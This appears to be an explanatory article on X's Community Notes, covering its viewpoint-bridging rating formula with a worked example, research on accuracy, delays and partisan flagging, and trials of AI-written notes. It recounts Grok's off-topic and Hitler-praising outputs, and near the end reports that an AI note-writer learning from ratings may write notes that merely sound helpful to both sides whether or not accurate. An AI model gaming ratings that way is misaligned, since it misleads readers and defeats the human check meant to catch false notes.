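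Published rules have limits too, because outsiders can't tell from them alone which instructions an AI is following. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders quickly found a recent instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction, but later blamed a code change for the praise, saying it had brought older instructions back into use.

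### How Community Notes works

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Everyone else sees a note only if it gets good ratings from people who usually disagree with one another. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta introduced a similar system in the United States in 2025, when it stopped using professional fact-checkers there.

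X does not ask volunteers about their politics. Its program works out their viewpoints from their past ratings, in which "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* with the formula

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. The viewpoints of the user and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after the program has allowed for viewpoint. In the basic version of the system, X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

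The program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ, so the program tends to attribute a note's popularity to viewpoint when it can.

Suppose there are 900 raters on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 100 on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. The baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the penalties are small enough to ignore.

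| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rating from the left** | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Average rating from the right** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Average of all 1,000 ratings** | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| **Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ** | −0.45 | 0 |
| **Note's appeal, *i*ₙ** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **Does X show it?** | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 on the left and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the right, which matches the ratings. Note A would easily win a simple vote because the left has nine times as many raters, but the formula scores Note B higher, which both sides find fairly helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can check the calculation.

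### How well Community Notes works

Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is fair, but both sides can share a mistake, so researchers have also checked accuracy. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined a random sample of 205 published notes about Covid vaccines, a politically divisive subject, and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate.

The main problem is that X does not show some accurate notes. If Note A correctly explains that most deaths after vaccination had other causes, but the right dislikes it, the formula will hide it, however good its evidence is. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of the posts, or 74%, X had not shown those notes to all users. The group has an interest in criticising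 X, but other researchers have also found that X shows only about a tenth of all proposed notes, though many of the rest may have been poor or unnecessary.

Published notes often arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that once a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over a post's whole life the reduction was much smaller, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

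A neutral procedure can flag one party's posts more often than the other's. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found in 2025 that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints support it, which is a reason to doubt that the gap reflects bias, though some Republicans might see it that way. Equal numbers would have been a poor test of neutrality if one party was posting more false claims.

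The volunteers also depend on the professional fact-checkers they sometimes replace. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 5% of English-language notes linked to a fact-checking organisation, and that notes about broader conspiracy theories were about twice as likely to do so. Without fact-checkers, volunteers would have less evidence to offer on some of the hardest subjects.

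AI could help with the shortage of published notes and the delays. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine several proposed notes on a post into one. They used another program to predict which version would appeal to people with different viewpoints. Participants preferred the AI's version to the best existing note about 75% of the time. The experiment measured what people found helpful, so it does not show that the AI's notes were more accurate.

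In July 2025 X began a trial that lets outside developers' AI systems write Community Notes. The systems cannot rate notes, and X shows a note they write only if human raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Every note has to pass this test, so an AI system gets no authority from its developer's reputation or its record on other subjects.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, describes the risks of having AI systems write notes. A system that learns from ratings may learn to write notes that sound helpful to both sides, whether or not they are accurate. AI systems could also produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate, and people may stop writing their own. The human raters would then have less time to check each well-written note, and would be most likely to miss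 false notes that neither side had reason to doubt.
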